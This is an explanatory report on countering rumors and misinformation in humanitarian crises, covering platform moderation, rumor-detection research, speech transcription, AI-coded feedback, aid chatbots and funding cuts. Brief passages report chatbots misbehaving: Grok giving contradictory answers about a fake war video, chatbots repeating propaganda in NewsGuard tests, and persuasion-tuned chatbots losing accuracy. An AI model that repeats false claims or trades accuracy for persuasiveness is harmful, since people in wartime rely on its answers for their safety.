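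Some Board members thought a label alone was too weak for the Haifa video and wanted Meta to stop recommending it. They argued that fakes can do serious harm in a war without causing immediate violence, for example by making it harder to hold governments to account. Their proposal seems reasonable for a page posing as a news outlet, but it would be risky to apply automatically to every video a detector flags. If people upload 100,000 genuine clips from a war and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, the platform would stop recommending 1,000 real clips. A witness in a blackout may not be able to appeal.

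Deletion can do more lasting damage, because footage of an attack may be evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on videos of killings circulated on social media. The Intercept reported in 2025, in an article listed in EU DisinfoLab's *Conflict & crisis Hub*, that YouTube had erased more than 700 videos documenting alleged Israeli human rights violations. YouTube removed them because the US had sanctioned the organizations that posted them, not because it thought they were fake, but investigators lose access to deleted videos in either case.

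Platforms could reduce this danger by keeping a secure copy of any war footage they remove and giving courts a way to request it. That would preserve evidence for later trials, but not public access during the war. It would also create a store of sensitive videos that governments may try to obtain, so platforms would need strict rules about access.

### Private messages, radio and speech

WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it can't attach fact-checks to false ones. But the app counts how many times a message has been forwarded, so WhatsApp can slow its spread. Since 2020, once a message has gone through at least five forwards, users can send it on to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the number of such messages then fell by 70%.

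But the strict limit takes effect late. If one person in each chat forwarded a message to five new chats, the usual maximum, it would reach 3,125 chats in the fifth round, before the strict limit applied. Each of those chats could be a group with hundreds of members. The limit also slows true warnings about shelling as much as false ones, and users can avoid it by saving a video and sending it as a new message.

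Some rumors never go through an app. In eastern Congo, miners told each other about the ghost coffin in conversation, and families argued with burial teams in person. A platform cannot label what a neighbor says or a presenter reads out on local radio.

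## Software and language models in rumor work

Software can now transcribe radio broadcasts, but early programs for handling rumors worked only on public posts. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete studied tweets about the Chilean earthquake, and a year later their paper *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011) tested whether a computer could separate believable news from doubtful news using only information visible on Twitter.

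### How early programs judged tweets

The researchers collected tweets on more than 2,500 topics that had suddenly become popular. A program picked out 747 of these topics as news. Seven paid online workers read ten tweets on each topic and judged whether the news was true. A topic got a label if at least five agreed. In a practice round the workers called almost everything "likely to be true", so the researchers removed that option.

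Another program learned to predict the workers' labels from four kinds of clue:

- the wording, such as question marks, emotional words and links
- the people posting, including the age of their accounts and their number of followers
- the topic as a whole, such as the share of its tweets with a link
- the pattern of spread, such as the length of the chains of retweets

The program's precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) and recall (the share of all positive cases that it found) were between 70% and 80%. Its answers were judged against the workers' opinions, and nobody checked whether the news was true. The program therefore learned to recognize news that looks believable, which can include a good hoax.

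Zhao and colleagues (2015) looked for rumors by searching for tweets that questioned a claim, using five patterns such as "is this true". Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter report in *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016) that only 52% of the candidates this search found in one collection, and 28% in another, were really rumors. The method can't find a rumor until somebody questions it, and people often don't question what a respected news outlet reports.

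### Why accuracy fell on new events

Zubiaga and colleagues trained a program to recognize a rumor from the tweet itself and the tweets before it. For example, a tweet about a gunman on the loose is easier to recognize as a rumor if earlier tweets said that nobody had identified him. To train the program, they asked journalists to read 5,802 widely shared tweets about five events, including the 2014 Sydney siege, and mark the rumors. The journalists marked 1,972.

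This collection, called PHEME, became a standard test. A later version covers nine events, including a hoax that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, according to *Is Dynamic Rumor Detection on social media Viable?* (2021). It also labels each rumor as true, false or unverified, and *All-in-one* (2018) reports that "true" was the most common label.

Many programs scored well on such collections by associating words specific to an event with a label. In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) found 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker in one collection, all labeled "true". Of these, 78 contained his name. Researchers usually divided tweets at random between training and testing, so a program could learn from the training tweets that "Paul Walker" meant "true" and then label the other Paul Walker tweets correctly.

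When Wu and Hooi tested programs only on events that were not in the training data, the best accuracy on a collection called Twitter16 fell from 90% to 44%. On PHEME, another collection, accuracy fell from 58–69% to 37–43%. The programs chose among four labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumor), so random guessing would score about 25%. *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) had already reported a gap of 37.5 points for one program. The lower scores matter more to an aid agency, because it would be using the programs on new events.

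Language models, the software behind chatbots, may cope better because they learn from a huge range of text before anyone gives them a rumor to classify. *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) trained a system on tweets from before the pandemic and tested it on COVID-19 rumors, where it beat older methods. But *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) found that language models did poorly on PHEME without carefully designed instructions. Even the good results may overstate how well language models would handle a new rumor, such as one about a road in Ituri, because the models were probably trained on later news reports about the events in these tests.

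### Posts written by AI

An agency that reads public posts might also want to filter out AI-written ones. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested whether software can do this, using 12,000 short texts about nine disasters. They started with 3,000 real posts and made three versions of each: one with only its spelling and grammar corrected, one that a language model wrote from the same facts, and an emotional rewrite of the model's version.

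In 14 tests, ready-made detectors had AUCs between 40% and 52%, about what random guessing would give. (AUC is also the measure used in the test of crisis videos.) With the threshold set to keep false alarms low, the best detector caught 3.6% of the AI posts. Training a detector on disaster posts raised its score to 82%. But a much simpler program that used only features such as hashtags, links and length scored 78% on a similar task, so the trained detector was probably responding mostly to formatting.

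Even a better detector of AI-written text would not show whether a message is true, which is what matters for most purposes. A flood victim may use a chatbot to translate a real call for help, and a person can write a lie without one. Zhou and Zhan recommend checking the claim against other evidence instead of trying to work out who wrote it.

### Turning speech into text

Many rumors never appear in writing. *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes Radiolytica, a pilot system that transcribes community radio in eastern Congo and looks for harmful content. Its developers hope to cover up to 150 stations. If each station broadcast for 12 hours a day, listening to all of them would take 225 people working eight-hour shifts, so the case for automation is strong.

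The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 speech recognition models on 39 African languages. The best had typical error rates of about one word in three, and the twelfth-ranked model had an error rate of 96%.

Speech recognition software makes more errors when people talk naturally than when they read aloud. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The best ready-made model that covered all of them had an average error rate of 52%, and further training on each language cut the best average to 31.5%. In Lingala, which many Congolese speak, one ready-made model had an error rate of 12% when people read aloud but 35% when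 they spoke freely. That model would probably transcribe a newsreader more accurately than callers to a phone-in program, who are more likely to bring up a rumor.

These rates can exaggerate the problem. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, report a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba, although only about 31% of the characters were wrong. One wrong tone mark makes the whole word count as an error, but a reader may still understand the word. Such a transcript could be good enough to find programs that mention vaccines.

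An automatic transcript in which each word has a 30% chance of being wrong isn't accurate enough for a warning. If the errors are independent, only about 3% of ten-word sentences will be entirely correct. A single error can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is dropped from "the road is not safe." Agencies should use transcripts to find passages worth hearing, and have someone who speaks the language listen to those passages before anyone acts on them.

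The most accurate models also need good equipment. On a single processor thread, the best model in Olufemi and colleagues' study took four to five times as long to process a recording as the recording lasted. A smaller version ran about four times faster than speech, with an average error rate 3.5 points higher. A local group without a reliable connection would usually do better with the smaller model.

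More speech recordings would help. CLEAR Global's *TWB Voice* collected speech in Hausa, Kanuri and Shuwa Arabic in northeast Nigeria in 2025. Microsoft lists a World Food Program USA project that is using humanitarian feedback to build speech tools for seven languages of West and North Africa.

### Translating feedback and sorting it

In northeast Nigeria, CLEAR Global added nine local languages to the aid response's language services, which had relied on Hausa. An evaluation found that the share of people who could get information in their main language rose from 31% to 83%, though written translations were of limited use where few people can read. Language models could extend this coverage cheaply, but in a 2026 study by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, a model rated the urgency of the same simulated emergency very differently depending on the language. An agency that used such a model to rank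 its messages could leave some people waiting longer because of the language they speak.

Language models have their best results in coding, the sorting of comments under fixed labels. Red Cross programs still do much of it by hand. The Community Engagement Hub's *Community Feedback Data Analysis*, a June 2026 guide for Ituri, told staff to sort comments into rumors, questions, suggestions, thanks and sensitive complaints. Haman (2026) tested 59 models on coding social media posts in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* The best cheap ones matched the benchmark's reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, and several could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

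At that price, a model could code the more than 530,000 comments that the Red Cross collected in Congo from 2018 for well under $100. But volunteers wrote those comments on paper, according to IASC's *The Grand Bargain in Practice*, so someone would have to type or scan them first.

The closest test to humanitarian work is by Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* They gave 46 versions of language models 150 invented interviews in which refugees described what they needed. Each model had to choose the main need, such as food or physical safety. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, allows for luck:

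α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two coders would disagree on 80% of interviews by chance but actually disagree on 8%, alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.8, or 0.9. Two experienced human coders reached 0.938 with each other. Measured against the humans' final labels, 32 of the 46 models reached at least 0.80, the usual standard for reliable coding, and the best reached 0.922. Letting a model reason before answering raised alpha substantially, in one case from 0.651 to 0.838.

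Of the 14 models that Marston and colleagues examined closely, 13 had particular trouble with physical safety, probably because people often hint at danger instead of naming it. Six were weak at recognizing discrimination, and tended to record a need for medical treatment when a clinic turned someone away because of who they were.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Suppose 300 of 10,000 comments are about threats, and a model misses 90 of them but codes everything else correctly. The model is 99% accurate but misses 30% of the comments that could save a life. Marston and colleagues therefore recommend that people systematically review the categories where models are weak and only spot-check the easy ones.

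Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the interviews in English. The results therefore provide little evidence about handwritten notes in Swahili or comments that have been translated twice. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, also offers AI coding in its data collection software.

Grouping comments into narratives is harder, because a new rumor has no label yet. Marston and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, created its own categories for interviews. Only 31% of its categories matched the human ones, and 42% were unreasonable. None of the 14 models in the humanitarian test was consistently good at choosing "other" when a need fitted no category. In Côte d'Ivoire, data managers noticed that they needed a new code because of comments under "other". If a model puts the first comments about a new rumor into existing categories, data managers could miss the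 rumor when it would be easiest to answer.

### Volunteers in Sudan's war

The best evidence on how people use these tools in a war comes from a study of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of more than 700 local volunteer groups that run community kitchens, medical aid and shelters. For *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 volunteers, then interviewed 15 of them in August and September 2026, including six who did not use generative AI in their work.

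In the survey, 49 of the 89 volunteers said they used it, mostly on their own phones. The most common uses were translation (45% of users), data analysis (43%) and social media posts (41%). Of all 89, 65% thought it was useful in fast-paced work, but only 42% thought its information was usually accurate. The volunteers were recruited through personal contacts and needed some internet access, so the most cut-off volunteers are probably missing.

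Some people turned to AI because the war kept them from reaching experts. One volunteer was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis center without a measuring tape and doubted he could return. He gave photographs to Google's Gemini to find out whether shadows would fall on the panels, then took the answer to the engineer who had installed them. Another imagined a girl having a seizure during fighting, when taking her to a doctor could get her killed. She would need help urgently, but nobody would be able to tell whether the chatbot's advice was right.

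Volunteers checked AI output mainly by asking people. A finance volunteer went over every figure, and others had colleagues with local knowledge review the text. One volunteer who used AI to draft project descriptions added the names and budgets himself.

The volunteers also set limits on their use of AI. A medical coordinator used it to organize material but not to decide what a community needed, because only the volunteers there knew the situation. A planner said that prices and exchange rates could change within a week, so the software's cost estimates were a starting point at best. Another volunteer warned that many people near the border with Chad don't understand Arabic, so a fluent Arabic message would be useless to them.

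For some, carrying a phone was dangerous. A relief worker who had been on the front line said that at the time "having a phone was itself a crime", because fighters searched phones for signs of support for the other side. He hid his phone or left it at the hospital.

Using AI even for layout could lead readers to suspect that it wrote the text. One team wrote a funding proposal and used AI only to organize it and make tables, but the donors told the team they thought AI had written the whole proposal. The public could similarly suspect an agency's answers to rumors, which is a reason to have a known person deliver them.

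### Chatbots that answer the public

A chatbot can reply to thousands of people at once, which no team of moderators can do. Signpost, an information service that the International Rescue Committee and Mercy Corps launched in 2015, has tested chatbots more than most organizations have. Under its existing routine for rumors, moderators look for them in comments and messages, and editors investigate and publish a reply. Signpost had earlier told its staff that nobody could yet safely build a generative chatbot to answer clients directly.

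By November 2024, Signpost was testing chatbots in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, in 11 languages, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). When someone asks a question, the software finds related passages in Signpost's articles. It sends them to a language model with the question and 166 rules that Signpost wrote, and the model drafts an answer. Newsday reported that local organizations vet the information and that people take over complex or sensitive questions.

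Early versions met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, according to the International Rescue Committee (IRC). Staff had to review each answer before sending it. Without that review, someone who asked four questions would have had about a one in three chance of getting four acceptable answers (0.75⁴ is about 0.32). The IRC has since built agents with stricter safeguards and tested them in eight countries, in some places letting them talk directly with users. *AI that Works for All*, a report from one of the project's funders, gives a total of 9,202 people served, but this figure doesn't show whether the answers were right or what people did with them.

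A chatbot that draws on an agency's own articles is less likely to make things up, but the articles can be out of date. ABC News warned that a chatbot could give dangerous advice if conditions changed and its information wasn't updated. For example, it might repeat yesterday's article saying a border crossing is open when the crossing closed this morning. Information about roads, borders or fighting should therefore have an expiry time, after which the chatbot passes the question to a person. The American Red Cross's chatbot, Clara, follows a decision tree and uses no generative AI, according to Alternatives Humanitaires. It can answer fewer questions than a generative chatbot, but staff can read every answer in advance.

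### Conversations that change beliefs

Some chatbots try to change a person's mind. In a trial of DebunkBot published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against each person's reasons over three rounds, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated subject. The arguments reduced belief by 20%, and this effect lasted much longer than the effects of most corrections. The conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, so people weren't just becoming more doubtful of everything.

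Tailoring the reply to each person's reasons seems useful for rumors too, since one parent may fear that a vaccine causes infertility and another may distrust the people giving it. But the participants had time for a long written conversation, and most of the theories concerned distant events. Someone deciding tonight whether to flee doesn't have that much time or the same reason to listen. A chatbot would also need good evidence, which nobody had about the missing Ebola money in Congo.

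The method also works for people spreading false stories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making a chatbot more persuasive can make it less accurate, so an agency should judge such a chatbot by the accuracy of its claims as well as by how many people it persuades.

### Chatbot mistakes about wars

People already ask general chatbots about war footage, and Grok's errors about the school in Minab were not isolated. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, Grok gave contradictory answers, sometimes within the same minute, and a user who asked only once would have had no sign of the contradiction.

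Chatbots can also repeat propaganda. In August 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the news. They repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Some of the questions assumed that the claim was true or came from a user trying to spread it, so people asking neutrally would have seen fewer errors. The models have also improved a great deal since then. But a chatbot that searches the web depends on what it finds, and a propagandist could supply much of the material available in a language with few news sites.

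Armed forces make such mistakes too. According to Ali and colleagues, CNN reported in September 2026 that an AI-assisted US military intelligence report had wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when someone found the error.

### Who else can read the questions

A question to a chatbot can reveal where someone is, what they fear and whom they want to avoid. ABC News described the records of an aid chatbot as a "honeypot" that hackers or a hostile government might want. The IRC says it removes personal details and locations, and that its technology partners have agreed not to train their models on its data. Such an agreement doesn't protect someone if a soldier searches their phone at a checkpoint.

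Removing names may not be enough to protect someone, because a language model can often infer where they live from other details. In Sudan, a volunteer who ran women's programs refused to give AI any lists of the people she helped. But three volunteers who described similar limits also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records. Ali and colleagues used GPT-6 to help translate their own interviews. They told participants beforehand, made places and roles less specific before submitting the text, and acknowledged that using the model was in tension with the fears people had described to them.

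An agency can avoid sending data to a company by running a downloadable model on its own server. One such model, GPT-oss-120b, scored 0.876 in Marston and colleagues' test, close to the best commercial models, but it was weak at recognizing discrimination. Smaller models that fit on a laptop are riskier. In Haman's test, one of them labeled only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts correctly, and sarcasm was common in the Congolese comments about "Ebola business". The agency also needs to guard its server, since soldiers can seize it.

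Voice notes need more care than text because a voice can identify the speaker. An army can also transcribe the same radio stations and chat groups as an aid agency, but to find critics instead of rumors. Agencies that build speech tools for small languages should expect this, and can reduce their contribution to it by keeping private recordings out of the data they publish and deleting them after coding.

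### Who answers for a wrong message

Suppose a chatbot tells a family that a road is safe, and they drive into an attack. The error could have come from an old article, a bad translation, the model or the employee who approved the answer. Marston and colleagues see responsibility as shared among those who write the instructions, choose the model, design the review and decide how to use the results. This fairly describes how errors happen, but it could leave the family with nobody to hold responsible.

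A volunteer who handles money for the Emergency Response Rooms took the stricter view that the person who uses the output has to check it. "We cannot leave it at 'It was the AI's fault,'" the volunteer said. Users do have a duty to check, but this puts a heavy burden on unpaid people who may have no safe way to do it. The organization whose name is on the message should answer to the public for it and give its staff the time and contacts they need to check it.

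The organization could require a named employee to approve each safety message and record its source and the time of the last check. It needs to settle this before an emergency because people may not agree on it under pressure. In the Sudan survey, 21% of the volunteers disagreed that urgent situations call for human review. If nobody can confirm that a road is safe, the chatbot should tell users this and give them the phone number of someone who may know more.

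## Which measures keep up when false content multiplies

Whether a measure can keep up with large numbers of easily made fakes depends largely on what increases its workload. A named employee can approve ten safety messages a day, but not a thousand. A fact-checker who examines posts one at a time has more work whenever the number of posts rises. The workload of a rumor tracker that answers recurring stories depends more on the number of stories than on the number of posts. The work of a radio station or volunteer network depends mainly on how many people it has to reach and in how many languages.

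### Ten times the posts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people start using AI to produce rumors about a crisis, and posts rise from 500 to 5,000 a day while distinct narratives rise from 12 to 15. A team that spends ten minutes checking each post would go from 83 hours of work a day to 833, and would need about 104 people on eight-hour shifts instead of about ten. A team that spends four hours a day checking and answering each narrative would go from 48 hours to 60, and would need seven or eight people instead of six.

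The narrative team's figure is slightly too optimistic because it leaves out the time spent reading posts to identify their narratives. At ten seconds a post, this takes 1.4 hours a day before the increase and 14 hours after it, so the team's total work grows by about half. The team could save most of that time by reading a random 500 of the 5,000 posts. The sample would almost certainly include any narrative that appears in 50 posts, but it would have a 19% chance of including a new claim that appears in only two.

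A community member in China told the IFRC that the effort of refuting rumors is "completely mismatched" with the effort of spreading them. That is true when responders answer posts one at a time, but less so when they address a narrative that many posts share. In Côte d'Ivoire, data managers grouped 1,757 rumors into 20 beliefs. Internews's COVID-19 project, Rooted in Trust, had tracked more than 23,000 rumors by March 2022 and published about 130 bulletins analyzing them, according to The Communication Initiative, or roughly one bulletin for every 177 rumors.

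Checking items one by one yields much less. *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance* (Sabet and Abbott, 2026) describes a platform that Internews set up in the Philippines with US money. Over several years, it exposed more than 21,000 false articles and posts, a number the team in the example would face in just over four days.

The weak point of the example is its assumption that the number of narratives hardly increases. AI can invent new stories as easily as it rewords old ones, and the news site with Russian links covered a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI. If the number of narratives also rose tenfold, the advantage would disappear. Such a rise seems unlikely, because people mostly repeat stories that fit what they already fear. The "Ebola business" rumor lasted for months in Congo with little help from AI. But nobody seems to have measured how the number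 of narratives changes when AI content increases.

### A fake evacuation order

Responding to narratives doesn't work when a claim is new and urgent. In August 2005, a rumor that a bomb was about to explode spread among pilgrims on a bridge in Baghdad. Close to a thousand people died in the crush or in the river below. Fluck calls the disaster the largest loss of civilian life in any single event after the 2003 invasion. A team that reported weekly, or even hourly, would have been too late.

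Staff have to check each new evacuation order, even if yesterday's was fake, because today's may be real. If five orders appear at once and one person needs three hours to check each, the last answer comes after 15 hours. With four more people, all five answers would come within three hours, but that may still be too long for a family deciding whether to leave.

Whoever issues the real orders can avoid some of the work of examining each fake by announcing every real order in one place, such as a particular radio station every hour on the hour. People can then check there for the real order, and the work grows only with the number of real orders, however many fakes there are. Aid agencies could do the same for food distributions and clinic closures.

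This works only if people trust the source and can hear it. In Tehran in June 2025, few people trusted either government, and the internet was down. It is also dangerous if people take silence to mean safety, because an army may attack without warning anyone.

There is no such shortcut for a forged video of an attack, because nobody can publish a list of attacks that didn't happen. Someone has to find out what happened at the place and time supposedly shown, usually by calling a person nearby. Detectors miss too many fakes to be relied on alone. The best reason to handle posts that repeat the same narrative together is that it frees staff to make those calls.

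### Staff and money

Dollar figures for rumor trackers are hard to find, but staffing gives some idea of the scale. Internews' team in Greece had officers who talked with refugees in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and French, others who dealt with the Greek authorities and aid agencies, and an analyst, a designer, web staff and managers. Together they answered one common rumor each weekday for about 60,000 refugees. A team like this could never check hundreds of posts a day, but it was useful because it chose questions that many people shared.

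Some of the team's cheapest work reached the most people. It recorded information for new arrivals and played it on the buses taking them to registration points. More than 14,000 people heard it.

Volunteers take more effort because each can cover only a small area. When cholera returned to Comoros in 2024, the Red Crescent trained 200 volunteers and ten supervisors for 79 villages, or about 2.5 volunteers per village. IFRC's *From context to consequence* (2026) reports that they sent nearly 2,900 alerts through a digital platform. The platform replied with messages that the health ministry had approved in advance, so nobody had to write each answer. This works for cholera because most people need the same advice, but it wouldn't work for a question about a particular road.

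A survey by Sabet and Abbott gives a rough idea of what a local news outlet costs to run. It covered outlets in 41 countries, including many small ones such as community radio stations in Liberia and Mozambique. The median outlet that had received US support lost about $50,000 in grants for 2025, or 35% to 40% of its revenue. That suggests a yearly budget of around $125,000 to $145,000 for an outlet with about 16 employees. The median media project of USAID, the US government's aid agency, cost $12 million over five years. One year of that funding would cover the whole budgets of at least 16 such outlets, although these projects also paid for training, legal help and security.

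Fact-checking organizations often depend on a few large funders. The Colombian news site La Silla Vacía got about 30% of its budget from Meta's fact-checking program and 9% from USAID, according to Reuters Institute's *Shattered by a perfect storm*. Its founder, Juanita León, expected Meta's money to end and laid off seven of the site's 40 journalists. Some fact-checkers run tiplines, phone numbers where people can forward suspicious messages. If a claim has already been answered, software can send that answer again, so staff mainly have to research new claims.

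An agency can also prevent rumors by explaining its own decisions. In a camp in South Sudan, residents had complained that their rations lacked salt, sugar and other foods. The organization in charge replaced half of each ration with vouchers for local shops but didn't explain why. Fluck reports that residents thought the food had run out or that the organization wanted to starve them into leaving, and violent demonstrations followed. Explaining the change clearly beforehand would have taken the same effort no matter how many versions of the rumor might otherwise have spread.

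### The measures compared

The last column of the table is a judgment based on the trials and field studies of each measure.

| Measure | What makes the work grow | Speed | Reach among people offline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every post by hand | Items | Hours, then days as the queue grows | Almost none | Good that corrections reduce belief, poor that checkers can keep up |
| Detection software | Items, at very low cost each | Seconds | Almost none | Poor on compressed crisis footage |
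| User-written notes | Items | About a day on average | None | Good for posts that get a note early, poor in crises |
| Fact-checking tipline | Different claims people send in | Immediate for an old claim, hours or days for a new one | Low | Fair, with small effects |
| Rumor tracker that answers narratives | Narratives | Days to a week | High if volunteers or radio stations deliver the answers | Fair for the corrections, weak for whole programs |
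| Checking urgent claims singly | Urgent items | Minutes with a contact nearby, otherwise hours | Depends on who delivers the answer | Individual cases only |
| Radio programs | Audiences and languages | The next broadcast | High | Mostly the experience of responders |
| Volunteers and local leaders | Communities | Minutes if they know the answer | High | Before-and-after comparisons |
| Prebunking videos | Audiences and languages | Weeks of preparation | Low | Good for recognizing a technique, little on behavior |
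| Fixing or explaining the aid | Faults and decisions in the aid | Days to many months | High | Suggestive, as with the transparent body bags |

The measures with the strongest trial evidence mostly reach people online. Those that reach people offline have weaker evidence, partly because experiments are much easier to run on a phone than in a village. An agency that chose measures using only the last column would neglect many of the 2.6 billion people without internet access (a figure from the UN's telecommunications agency, cited by the IFRC).

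Radio and volunteer programs are also less exposed to a flood of AI content, because a volunteer has the same villages to visit even if 4,500 more posts appear online. A cloned voice can still reach a village by phone. These programs also need paid staff all year, and many lost their funding in 2025.

### What the cuts removed

In the Rohingya camps of Bangladesh, the decline began earlier. Melissa Everleigh of BBC Media Action writes in the IFRC's report that successive funding cuts since 2021 have made rumor tracking there a lower priority. Rumors still spread through Facebook and WhatsApp, and from phone to phone over Bluetooth, where a keyword search can't find them. Eight young men whom BBC Media Action interviewed in the camps in early 2025 described rumors about aid cuts, among other subjects, so a cut can start new rumors while leaving fewer people to answer them.

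The cuts then became much larger. USAID had paid for about 55% of the humanitarian response in the camps, according to Crosby Medlicott in The Independent. By December 2, 2025, donors had provided 49.7% of the money agencies had requested for the year, compared with 64.1% in 2024 (Bonik Barta (2025), *Int’l donors provide under half of requested funding, ignoring interim govt’s appeal*). In June 2026 UNHCR warned that essential services for 1.2 million refugees were at risk (Carmo (2026), *UN urges world not to forget Rohingya refugees*). None of these figures is specific to rumor work, but agencies are unlikely to expand that work when they can't pay for enough food.

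The end of US aid programs also affected Internews, which had developed rumor tracking. USAID had helped pay for its Ebola work in Liberia and for Fluck's manual. In January 2025 the new US administration ordered a stop to foreign aid programs and payments, including payments for work already done. Sabet and Abbott identified 54 USAID projects whose main purpose was to support independent media, and the government canceled all but a small one in Cuba. Internews' American arm, Internews Network, had reported revenue of $124 million in fiscal 2023. It and IREX, a similar organization, laid off hundreds of staff and closed dozens of offices.

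Internews survived. Its European arm became the largest member of the group because it took no US government money. It also took over security, IT and the contracts of many project staff, according to Internews Europe's *Annual Report & Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

Local stations had less to fall back on. Internews' *Crisis in Journalism* (2025) estimates that the US had been spending about $150 million a year directly on journalism and media support. Eye Radio, the only independent national FM station in South Sudan, cut its staff from 47 to 12. In Congo the cuts affected at least 77 community stations, many in areas of armed conflict. These stations also lost income from US-funded health campaigns. Some were in the east, where the Ebola outbreak began the following year, and it isn't clear how many had recovered from the cuts by then.

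Other donors mostly didn't make up the difference. In Sabet and Abbott's survey, 48% of respondents said support from other international donors fell in 2025, while 22% said it rose. The South African research institute SAIIA (2026) also found other funders unwilling or unable to fill the gap.

The people who documented the damage had some stake in it. Sabet and Abbott both used to work for USAID. Internews' European arm, which led the other assessment, lost no US money, but its American sister organization and many of its local partners did. The fall in staff is still easy to believe, because the median number of employees at former US grantees dropped from 16 to 10, while about 30 outlets without US support had a smaller change that could be due to chance. Respondents also thought the biggest effect was an increase in disinformation in their countries, but this is an impression, since the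 survey didn't measure false content.

### Why money can't replace local trust quickly

Much of what the funding supported would still be lost if the funding returned. After the Arab Spring, BBC Media Action spent years training some 200 Libyan journalists. Their outlet, El Kul, gained more than 1.3 million Facebook followers and gave practical information to survivors of the 2023 dam collapse in Derna. The US took over the funding in 2024 and canceled it in 2025. When Sabet and Abbott published their study in April 2026, El Kul had not posted for two months. A new donor could open another page within days, but it wouldn't have El Kul's followers or its journalists' contacts.

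The way the programs ended may also make new ones harder to start. USAID ordered its staff not to reply to messages from local organizations they had worked with for years. Those organizations will have good reason to doubt the next donor that promises a long partnership.

Spending large sums during an emergency doesn't solve the problem either. In Congo in 2026, the most persistent rumor was about the Ebola money.

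Trust in an aid organization can grow during a disaster even when false claims about it spread. The Canadian Red Cross measures public trust in its work every year and runs short surveys after major emergencies. In 2024, as wildfires burned about 30% of the homes in the town of Jasper, a false campaign claimed that the organization was absent and that donations wouldn't reach residents. Surveys afterward found that trust in the organization had risen in the area, even though many people still believed the false claims. The Canadian Red Cross thinks trust rose because people saw it working and received its help. These are its own figures, and it was already well known before the fire, unlike an agency that is new to a war zone.

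Most rumor trackers have been too short-lived to build a volunteer network. Internews' project in Haiti ran for about five months and the one in Liberia for about ten. In Nepal, the earthquake struck in April 2015, but the tracker didn't start until July. Aleph (2023), which evaluated a later phase of Rooted in Trust in 13 countries, found better access to verified information but listed short-term funding among the problems. An existing volunteer network can start on the first day, and it will usually have to, because national authorities and local communities manage about 94% of disasters without international help, according to the IFRC.

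Such a network is hard to fund between emergencies. In *Truth on the Frontlines*, Ayala Iacucci and Akbari say that money for this work usually comes out of general humanitarian or media budgets. They want donors to set aside funds for it and tie that money to measurable results. The IFRC asks governments for flexible funding, with priority for community-run rumor tracking.

The two proposals are compatible, but a lot depends on which results donors measure. If they count rumors logged or posts checked, they will reward the work that AI can multiply most easily. They could instead measure how long people waited for an answer to an urgent rumor, and whether a village still has someone to ask a year after the project ends.
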